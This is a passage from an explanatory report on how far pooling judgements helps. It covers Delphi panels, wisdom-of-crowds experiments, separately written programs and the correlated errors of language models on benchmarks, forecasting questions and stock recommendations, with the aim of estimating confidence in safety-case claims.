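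There is also some evidence against Dalkey's finding that the feedback itself improves the answers. In two later studies with a control group, people who merely answered again did as well as people who saw feedback, or better. In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND, where Delphi was invented, Sackman (1974) went further. He called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique" and advised against using it until experiments had established its principles. The studies since then make his judgment look too severe, but they support only a modest advantage over averaging.

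### Does seeing other people's answers help?

Delphi's organisers hope that panellists will learn from each other between rounds. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested whether people do this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). Twelve groups of twelve students in Zurich answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders there were in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw every answer. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by conforming.

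When the students could see others' answers, their own answers moved much closer together, but the error of the group's answer fell only slightly. The true value also tended to lie near the edge of the group's range, or outside it, where someone relying on the group would be less likely to look. The students nevertheless became more confident.

The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls a lot and the group's error hardly changes, the members' average squared error must have fallen by nearly as much as diversity did. The individual students therefore became more accurate, but the group gained little accuracy.

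The students also tended to guess too low before they had seen one another's answers. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean as the group's answer because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the first answers was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%.

This makes the slight improvement hard to interpret. The ordinary average that some groups saw was too high, on one question by a factor of 14, while most students' guesses were too low. Moving towards the average could therefore bring a group closer to the truth because the two opposite errors partly cancelled. The experiment also had only 24 group answers in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

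Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, were surprised by Lorenz's result and ran a similar experiment with discussion. Students answered 16 questions, discussed each for 90 seconds in online groups of eight to ten, and answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who answered twice without discussion did not improve significantly on any question. But these scores measure individual errors, which normally fall when people move towards a reasonably accurate central estimate. Lorenz's students also improved by this measure, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

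A more direct reply came from Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, who looked at the error of the group's average. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40. They assigned people at random to one of three conditions:

- In a decentralised network, everyone saw the answers of an equal number of other members.
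- In a centralised network, some members' answers reached far more people than others' did.
- In the control condition, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

In the decentralised networks, the group's average became reliably more accurate even as the answers grew more alike. The average improved because, much as with Dalkey's holdouts, people with better first answers revised them less, which pulled the average towards those answers. In the centralised networks, the result depended on whether the influential members were right. In a dissertation of the same title, Becker (2018) concludes that independence is not always necessary for a group to be accurate. A Delphi panel resembles the decentralised network, since every panellist receives the same summary and none is more prominent than another.

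Whether influence helps also depends on the first answers. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. A group's average was more likely to improve when the first answers included a long tail of very high guesses. A few absurd guesses can dominate a plain average, and interaction reduces their weight by giving some other members more influence. This benefit probably matters little for leaf probabilities, because no answer can exceed 100% and taking the median already limits the effect of most absurd answers.

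None of these mechanisms helps much when most of the panel finds the same wrong answer convincing. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a test of a version of Delphi on questions with a single correct answer that people could work out by logic. Groups easily went wrong when a question suggested a compelling but wrong answer. People who first admitted they were unsure learned more than those who were confidently wrong. On such questions, the holdouts are the wrong people to follow, and the majority's agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

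### Dependence among real experts

Students guessing at almanac facts may make unusually correlated errors because none of them knows much about the subject. Experts' errors can be correlated too. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, economists' errors were so highly correlated that even a very large panel of them would have an effective panel size below two.

Economic forecasters all watch the same economy, so other fields might be different. Engineers and scientists use a family of methods called structured expert judgement for questions such as how likely a component is to fail. In many of these studies, the experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, so a researcher can compare the experts' errors. Wilson (2017) made this comparison for a collection of past studies in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* and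 found dependence between the experts' judgements, although most formulas for combining such judgements assume independence.

Some of this dependence comes from schooling. Engineers who learned the same methods tend to leave out the same considerations, and two people who trained under the same teacher may do so even if they have never met. Some also comes from the literature. If the best-known report on emergency shutdowns covers only companies that handled them well, everyone who relies on it will be too optimistic about the next shutdown.

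The organiser can add to the problem through the briefing pack and the wording of the questionnaire. Panellists usually need some common background, but a mistake in the pack affects all of them. Rowe and Wright warn that a figure in a question can act as an anchor, and that people choose differently between the same two policies depending on whether the question counts lives saved or lives lost. All the panellists answer the same questionnaire, so adding more of them does not correct its wording.

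People in similar positions can also share a bias without sharing any documents. Rowe and Wright cite a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, although as few as 33% of new businesses survive. Each entrepreneur knew different things about a different business, but the average of their answers would still be far too high, because most of them focused on their own case and neglected how often businesses fail. Staff who estimate whether their own company would shut down a dangerous model could easily make the same mistake.

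### Separately written programs

Safety engineers tested a similar assumption about computer programs in the 1980s. Some critical systems ran several versions of a program, written by separate teams to the same specification, and took a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million test cases.

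Six of the separately written programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of these tests eight programs failed at once. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 130 joint failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everybody. Let θ be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on a given input. For two programs written separately,

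P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence gives only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A program then fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and two programs fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence predicts. This happens even if the programmers never copied from each other or read the same textbook.

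After these results, engineers could no longer justify a claim of one failure in a million by multiplying the failure rates of two programs. They needed evidence of how often the programs fail together, which is very hard to get when failures are rare. The aviation software standard DO-178B, published in 1992, treats dissimilar versions as protection on top of normal checking because the amount of protection usually can't be measured.

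Diverse software can still be worthwhile, because a second program helps whenever the first fails alone. Even in the invented example, the two programs fail together only a tenth as often as one program fails. A panel can likewise be worthwhile even when its members' errors are correlated.

### What people bring to a panel

People can at least bring different information, much of it from private experience. An engineer assessing the shutdown claim may have worked through an emergency in which a manager delayed the order to switch off, and may never have written the incident down. A confidentiality agreement may stop a lawyer from publishing what a contract says.

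The experiments suggest that a second round is useful in large part because panellists know different things. Sniezek's panellists, who all had the same information, gained nothing from Delphi, whereas Jolson and Rossow's experts gained on questions from their own field. Dalkey argues that even the less knowledgeable members can help, since the best-informed person seldom knows everything the others know, but he could not tell how much of that extra knowledge reached the group's answer.

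Some of what only one panellist knows probably does not reach the rest of the group. Gürçay and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups concentrated on information everybody had and neglected what only one member knew. A median doesn't pass on this knowledge either, because it includes the engineer's 60% but not the story of the delayed order. For that reason Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting anonymous reasons from every panellist, including those near the middle. The reasons can show whether two experts who agree have separate evidence or have read the same document. They are also useful when human panels disagree with each other, as panels of cybersecurity experts do, because the organiser can look for the fact or experience that only one panel had.

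## Benchmarks with known answers: how often different models make the same mistake

Researchers test whether language models make mistakes independently by giving many models the same questions and comparing which questions each model gets wrong. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with an answer key, are convenient for this because public leaderboards already hold answers from hundreds of models.

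Two models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them, even if their errors are unrelated. Researchers therefore look at the errors alone. Some count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Others score each answer as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and calculate the correlation between two models' scores. Only the correlation can be used to calculate an effective panel size.

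### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its data from two leaderboards. On Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models there were both wrong, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance, and every pair agreed more often than chance would predict.

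Chance is a low standard, though, because exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting, and people who fell for them would also agree with each other. Kim and his co-authors acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that their measure ignores this.

To see which pairs agree most, they ran a regression of the agreement rate on what the two models had in common. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, where many developers keep the architecture secret, a shared company added only 2.2 points and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair. (On Hugging Face the same difference in accuracy added 5 points.)

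*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend, using a measure that also uses the probabilities models give to each option. This is awkward for a panel's organiser, who would most like to include the strongest models.

Some pairs of models on Helm gave nearly identical wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim's team knew of no public link between the two. An organiser who relied on brand names to choose different models could include what is effectively the same panellist twice.

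### A vote among nine models

Kohli measured error correlations in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calculated how much these correlations reduced accuracy. In the main test, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. A second test, SNLI, used the same task with different sentences. In a third, AlphaNLI, the models chose which of two explanations fit a situation better. Each test had 1,000 items.

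| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective size of the nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective size of ten people | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

On the main test, the panel did about as well as its best member, but scored 22 points lower than nine independent models of the same individual accuracy would have. On the other two tests, it did worse than its best member.

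Even a unanimous panel was much less reliable than independence would imply. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The models may make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everybody, which is the explanation Eckhardt and Lee gave for separately written programs. Kohli allowed for this by sorting the items into three levels of difficulty, according to how much the hundred people had disagreed. The 94% prediction comes from simulating independent votes with each model's actual error rate at each level. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten levels instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which reduced the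 average correlation from 0.39 to 0.06.

The control accounts only for how hard people find an item. An item that is easy for people but hard for nearly every model would count as a shared error, though it could reasonably be called a hard item instead. The label doesn't matter for pooling, because the vote is wrong either way. Kohli's result still rules out the explanation that models mainly fail together on items where people are also divided.

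The answer key may also be wrong on some items. All nine models were marked wrong on 51 MNLI items, though not always with the same answer, and an average of about 35% of people agreed with the panel. Some of these answers are probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed with each other, the effective panel size was still only 2.67.

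Ten people did much better on the same measure, with effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8, which correspond to error correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli drew ten answers at random for each item from the hundred on record, so these figures describe ten strangers rather than a real panel of experts with the same training. People also had an advantage because the answer key was the majority view of their own group. The errors of economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had correlations of 0.58 and 0.80, so they were less independent than those of Kohli's models, but the tasks were too different to tell which make better panellists.

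Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5, but the panel's effective size stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the effective size fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

More complex ways of combining the votes did not help much either. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement without seeing the right answers, made the MNLI result slightly worse, at 70.7%. This is not surprising, because a method based on agreement tends to give more weight to models that share a mistake and less to the one that avoids it. Weighting the models by their known accuracy gave 72.2%. Across these tests and a fourth, in which models judged which of two chatbot answers was better, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap.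 Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on the fourth test but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

### Larger panels and other subjects

Adding more models to Kohli's tests did not raise the effective size. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections of items. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the models' errors gave effective sizes of 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, slightly below what Kohli found with nine models.

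Li and his colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring loses information when people themselves disagree. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the last, a model that gives the second label is closer to human opinion than one that gives the third. They compared the share of the panel that chose each label with the share of people who did, and asked how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The answers were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people.

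The same authors also used a different calculation, which measures how varied the models' errors are, and got larger sizes of 4.2 to 6.5. More varied errors do not guarantee a more accurate average, so an organiser who wants accurate estimates should use the smaller figures.

Li's team also separated the panel's constant bias towards certain labels from errors that vary by item. The constant bias made up 11%, 5% and 0.1% of the squared error. Most of the models' shared error therefore depended on the item, so an organiser could not have removed it by subtracting a fixed correction.

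The most favourable result for panels comes from online shopping. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) used models to check product data, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. They ran seven models with three prompts each, making 21 panellists, and tested them on 12,726 products. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 panellists were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Yet the majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single panellist.

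The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Each family contributed only one model, so the 0.53 is the correlation between a model and itself under a different prompt. Rewriting the prompt therefore changed many of the mistakes, but changing the model changed more of them. Three prompts to one model gave an average accuracy of 89.9%, and one prompt to each of three models gave 91.8%.

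The comparison is somewhat unfair to the best single panellist, because the panel helped decide which answers counted as correct. Scarinci's team started with automatically generated labels and accepted them without human review whenever the panel agreed, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 12. If the other accepted labels are wrong at the same rate, the panel's true accuracy was about 93%. Its lead over the best panellist would then disappear only if that panellist had been right on at least half of the panel's undetected mistakes, which seems unlikely but possible.

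The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous decisions in the sample, compared with a 9% error rate among Kohli's unanimous items. However, zero errors in 100 cases is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, which would be too high for a leaf that needs 99.3% confidence.

Law produced the opposite result for a large panel. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The majority vote was right on 84.3%, well below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. When models failed on a question, 87% of the time they chose the same wrong option. (This should not be set beside Kim's 60% without knowing exactly how each was counted. When only one or two models fail, a high figure is easy to reach by chance.)

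At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique's team also conclude from this that the group "knows" the answers but cannot extract them by voting. That does not follow, because with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

Setting the average member beside the best one makes these results look less contradictory:

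| Panel | Average member | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models on MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Scarinci and colleagues, 21 panellists | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |

In all three cases the vote beat the average member by 4 to 10 points. It lost to the best member in the Colombian study because that panel included much weaker models, some of which were right less than 60% of the time.

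In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave five models 500 everyday calculations, such as the interest on a deposit. No model got more than 63% right. The correlations between models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, which is at least as high as Kohli's average and would make the five models worth between 1.4 and 2.0 independent ones. The authors describe these correlations as partial complementarity, but a better reason for optimism is that the models tended to make different kinds of mistakes. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong formula relatively often, while a larger share of Grok 4's errors were in rounding.

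### Why models share errors

Training data is the obvious possible cause of these shared mistakes, since every large developer collects much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasts, puts it first among three possible causes, followed by similar tuning on human feedback and similar architecture.

In theory, models trained on the same data should share some errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) trained on one dataset. Some of the classifiers' errors come from randomness in training, and retraining with a new random seed can correct these. Others arise because the dataset is unrepresentative, and then every classifier tends to fail on the same cases. For example, if the data include no examples of some unusual but well-qualified group of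 job applicants, all the classifiers may reject everyone in that group.

If this group makes up 1% of the population, the chance that a random sample of 100 people contains none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A sample of about 460 would reduce that chance to 1%, but retraining on the original 100 would not help. For the shutdown claim, the missing group might be companies that hesitated to switch off a profitable system and never wrote about it. If no developer could have collected those cases, models from ten developers would all lack them.

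Few experiments vary only the training data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) comes closest, using standard datasets from research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing training data reliably increased how often the same people received a bad outcome from every system. Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, which depended on the method of adaptation.

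For language models, a clean test would train several models with the same architecture and procedure, some on the same documents and others on different ones, and compare how often they make the same mistakes. No such experiment appears to exist yet. *Double Trouble* (2026) has a suitable design, with small, 310-million-parameter models trained on either shared or non-overlapping English documents, but it examines how the models represent language internally, not whether they make the same mistakes.

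Cost is probably a large part of the reason. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the cost of training severely limits pretraining experiments, and proposes running several experiments in one training run to save money. That would not help here, because comparing errors requires at least two separately trained models.

Without an experiment, the pattern of correlations gives some clues about the cause. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only slightly higher between models from the same company (0.44) than between models from different companies (0.39). The three most similar pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. If each developer's own choices of architecture and tuning were the main cause, models from the same company should be much more alike than models from competitors. The pattern instead suggests a cause common to the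 whole industry, and public training text is a good candidate.

Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, and a comparison between companies cannot reveal its effect when every company uses it. Kim's estimate of 7.6 points for a shared architecture does not isolate the effect of architecture either. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted versions of the same released model, so they share trained weights, and therefore data, as well as a design.

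Tuning after the main training may make models more likely to share mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and others that found a single model's answers varied less after developers tuned it on human feedback. If different companies reward the same style of cautious, helpful answer, their models could also become more like each other, but there is less evidence for this.

Developers also sometimes train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. This could copy mistakes directly from one company's model to another's. It might explain why an occasional pair of models makes nearly identical errors, but developers seldom disclose enough about their training data for anyone to check.

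Manrique's team looked at the questions that almost every model missed and found several causes that have little to do with how the models reason. Some questions referred to a specific government resolution that was missing from the prompt. One concerned a 2024 court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data. Others had "both" or "none of the above" as the right answer, and the models chose a more specific option. One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

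Missing documents and recent events matter for safety cases too, because an assessor may ask about an unpublished protocol or a new kind of model.

Faulty questions, by contrast, can create a correlation where none exists. Suppose two models each miss 10% of questions independently, and the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions. On those questions, the key marks correct answers wrong, so it usually marks both models wrong. The measured error correlation would be about 0.3, although the true one is zero. If the models each missed 30% of questions instead, the same key would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

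This casts some doubt on the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, faulty questions account for a growing share of their recorded errors, and those errors will look alike even if the models' real mistakes do not. Kim's and Goel's results may reflect real convergence, but part of the trend could come from faulty answer keys.

An answer key can also hide shared errors if its author used language models to write it. Kohli avoided the newer version of one benchmark because GPT-4o and Claude had been used to help decide some of its answers. A mistake that those models shared with the panel would have counted as correct.

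Shared training data is probably a major cause, and it best explains why models from competing companies fail together almost as often as models from the same company. Nobody has measured how much of the 0.39 it accounts for. Part of the rest must come from ambiguous items and questionable answers in the answer key, which would affect any panel.

### From right and wrong answers to probabilities

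A panel that estimates leaf-node confidence gives probabilities, but most of these benchmarks record only whether an answer was right. Goel and colleagues point out that two models giving an option 51% and 49% choose different answers although their estimates are almost the same, while two giving it 51% and 99% choose the same answer although the first is close to guessing. The second difference would matter a great deal to a safety assessor who needs more than 99% confidence in a leaf, but right-or-wrong scoring doesn't record it.

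Scoring answers only as right or wrong can make models look more independent than they are. Suppose that a model's tendency to err varies across questions according to a normal distribution, and that the model answers wrongly whenever this tendency passes a threshold. For two models that are each wrong half the time, a correlation of 0.39 between their right-or-wrong results would then correspond to a correlation of 0.58 between their underlying tendencies. The ceiling on effective panel size would drop from 2.6 to 1.7.

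Scoring answers only as right or wrong can also make numerical answers look more alike than they are. Herambourg and colleagues asked five models for the balance on a $50,000 deposit after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. Two gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. The others answered $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45. Right-or-wrong scoring would record three models failing together, but two of the wrong answers were too high and one was too low, so the median of the five was correct.

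The accuracy of a vote depends on whether the panellists who are wrong choose the same option, whereas the accuracy of a median or an average depends on whether they err in the same direction and by how much. Kohli's gap of 22 points therefore cannot be converted into an expected error for a panel that estimates probabilities, but it is a good reason to suspect that such a panel will also have shared errors.

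Two studies provide more direct evidence from numerical answers. In the third part of Kim's study, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

That figure is probably too high, because any mistake in the human rating affects both models' measured errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' and all the errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be 0.5. A subjective rating is a weak substitute for a known answer, and an organiser would have the same problem if they tested a safety panel against a single expert's opinion.

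*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports even higher correlations. In that study, language models supplied starting estimates for statistical regressions. Across 34 estimates, Claude Opus 4.7's errors correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini models, whose errors correlated at 0.99 with each other.

Much of this seems to have come from confusing a variable's overall association with the outcome with its effect when the other variables stay constant, which is what a regression often needs. The two can differ greatly. Houses with more bedrooms tend to cost more, but among houses of the same floor area an extra bedroom may add little to the price. The models' errors shared a component that reflected this difference. When the researchers removed it, the correlations fell on real datasets, though not in a test with randomised data. The exact figures are uncertain because there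 were only three models and 34 estimates, but on the real datasets a clearer question might have improved the panel more than a fourth model would have.

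## Forecasting records: shared errors when models give probabilities

Leaf nodes need probabilities, and forecasting platforms hold many that anyone can check against events. On Metaculus, for example, people estimate how likely a company is to announce plans to go public before July, and after the deadline everyone can see whether it did. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

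### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all of which had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model received the question with some background and had to reply with a number and no reasoning. Spiro took a model's error to be its probability minus the outcome. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of about 0.75 and 0.74. The mean was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". (Spiro puts their effective panel size at about 1.3, but that is the ceiling for any number of such models. For three, the formula gives 1.2.)

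All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini.

Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, since Spiro asked newer models old questions. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models gave it more than 95% or less than 5% and all three were right. Without the 154 marked questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, so leakage does not seem to explain the result.

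The check is rough, though. It keeps any question whose outcome only one or two of the models had read, and it throws out questions that a well-informed forecaster could have been sure about. Each remaining question was hard for at least one model, which is probably part of why GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.242 and 0.248 on the set, hardly better than answering 50% every time.

### Every forecaster faces the same outcome

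The figure of 0.77 isn't directly comparable with the error correlations that researchers such as Kim and colleagues measured on classification tasks. A good enough model could answer every benchmark question correctly, but even an ideal forecaster makes errors. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, the ideal forecast is 80%, and Spiro's measure records an error of −20 points if the event happens and +80 points if it doesn't. Everyone who gave a good forecast gets nearly the same error, because they all face the same outcome.

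Let p be the true probability of an event, meaning the best estimate that the available information allows, and let o be the outcome. A forecaster answers p + a, where a is the forecaster's own mistake. The measured error is then

(p + a) − o = a + (p − o)

The second part is the same for everybody, and its variance is p(1 − p). Now take two forecasters who know p for every question and each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Suppose p(1 − p) averages 0.16, as it would if every event had either an 80% or a 20% chance. The correlation between their measured errors is

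0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) = 0.94

These forecasters' errors are unrelated, yet by this measure they are more alike than Spiro's models. Under the formula for effective panel size, ten of them would count as 1.06 panellists. But averaging ten of them would reduce their noise from 10 points to about 3, the full reduction expected from ten independent panellists.

Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction. On the same 568 questions, the Metaculus community's forecast had a Brier score of 0.084. That score includes the chance in the outcomes as well as the community's own mistakes, so chance contributes at most 0.084. From the models' Brier scores, leans and correlations, one can work out that the average variance of their errors was about 0.163 and the average covariance about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both gives

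(0.125 − 0.084) / (0.163 − 0.084) ≈ 0.52

If the outcomes contained no chance, there would be nothing to subtract and the correlation would stay at 0.77. The models' real error correlation on these questions was therefore between about 0.52 and 0.77, leaving aside sampling error. That is still high, since even at 0.52 an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Part of the correlation reflects shared ignorance rather than faulty reasoning, because the models had only the background text and their training data, while the community could follow the news as long as a question was open.

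Spiro also writes that consulting all three models is only marginally more informative than consulting one, which seems a little too pessimistic. The same figures imply that a plain average of the three models' forecasts would have scored about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and a mean of 0.175 for the models individually. Even with that improvement, the panel would have remained far behind the human community.

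Spiro says that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the models' correlation is three to five times higher. The human figure is doubtful for yes-or-no questions. If p(1 − p) averaged 0.08, two people with unrelated mistakes would have a measured correlation as low as 0.2 only if they were wrong by about 57 points on a typical question, a much larger error than competent forecasters make.

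Spiro cites a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick for the figure. They studied economists' forecasts of economic indicators from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*. Those forecasts are quantities, not probabilities of events. A fair comparison would use individual Metaculus forecasters' errors on the same 568 questions, measured in the same way.

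### Leaning the same way

The models' shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of shared error. The effects of chance on individual questions tend to cancel out, so chance affects a forecaster's average error less as the number of questions grows. If p(1 − p) averages 0.16, chance would typically move the average error over 568 questions by only 1.7 points. The leans of 7, 12 and 14 points are at least four times as large. Some of the questions probably concerned related events, which would increase the effect of chance, but hardly enough to produce a lean of 14 points. Averaging the three models still leaves a lean of 11 points.

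Spiro's experiment does not show why the models lean towards "yes". Most questions on Metaculus resolve as "no", so a model that gives too little weight to this base rate will overestimate the probability of most events. The prompt may have made this worse by forbidding reasoning, and newer models that search the news and think before answering may lean less. In a safety case, the effect depends on how the claim is worded. A lean towards "yes" would make a panel overconfident if the organiser asked whether staff will follow the shutdown protocol, but too pessimistic if the organiser asked whether they will ignore it. An organiser can easily test for this by asking separate panellists for each probability and checking whether the two averages add up to 100%.

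The models may have picked up their biases from people. Spiro sorted 259 of the questions into five subjects and compared the models' average error in each with the human community's. For questions that resolved before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. For example, both models and people gave probabilities about 25 points too high on technology. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28.

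As Spiro acknowledges, a correlation across five subjects is weak evidence, and this one falls from 0.87 to 0.55 without technology. Only 16 of the earlier questions were about technology, so chance alone could move an average error by about 10 points. It would also move the models' average and the human average in the same direction, because the outcomes were the same. Inherited bias is plausible, since the models learned from what people wrote, but these data can't establish it.

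Biases in people's forecasts vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) described a study of about a million resolved questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Spiro also tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters, because people who consult the models would make less independent panellists. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models would have given. But they also moved towards the truth, and after allowing for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the models had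 no influence.

### Three models that nearly always say "buy"

The models' shared lean was even stronger in stock picking. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, between February and November 2026. Zhang counted a "buy" as correct if the price was higher about a month later. There were 189 cases in which all three models made a recommendation on the same stock and date. All three recommended buying in 97.0% of the cases in calm markets and 95.6% of those after a fall in the market.

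The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model at 60.1%. A majority vote of three independent voters with that average accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

The shared outcome matters here too, to an extreme degree. Any three advisers who always say "buy" will be right and wrong together, even if one studied the accounts and another ignored them. The correlation of 0.96 therefore mostly reflects the fact that the models gave the same advice, though it correctly implies that a vote among them was pointless.

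Zhang's method also leaves out a good deal of disagreement, because it does not count "hold" as a recommendation. Claude made 1,109 recommendations, DeepSeek 746 and Gemini 685, but all three made one on the same occasion only 189 times. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's recommendations were "sells", but both other models also made a recommendation on only a handful of those occasions. If Zhang had asked for the probability that each stock would rise, the models might have differed much more.

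The models' accuracy followed the market. In calm periods, 53.2% of the stocks rose, and Claude and Gemini were right slightly less than half the time. After a fall, when 61.9% of stocks went on to rise, they were right 62.8% and 64.0% of the time. They were still recommending nearly every stock, so their accuracy rose because more stocks did, not because they had become better at picking them. Likewise, a panel that calls almost every safety claim true would have an excellent record for as long as almost every claim was true.

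### When pooling forecasts helps

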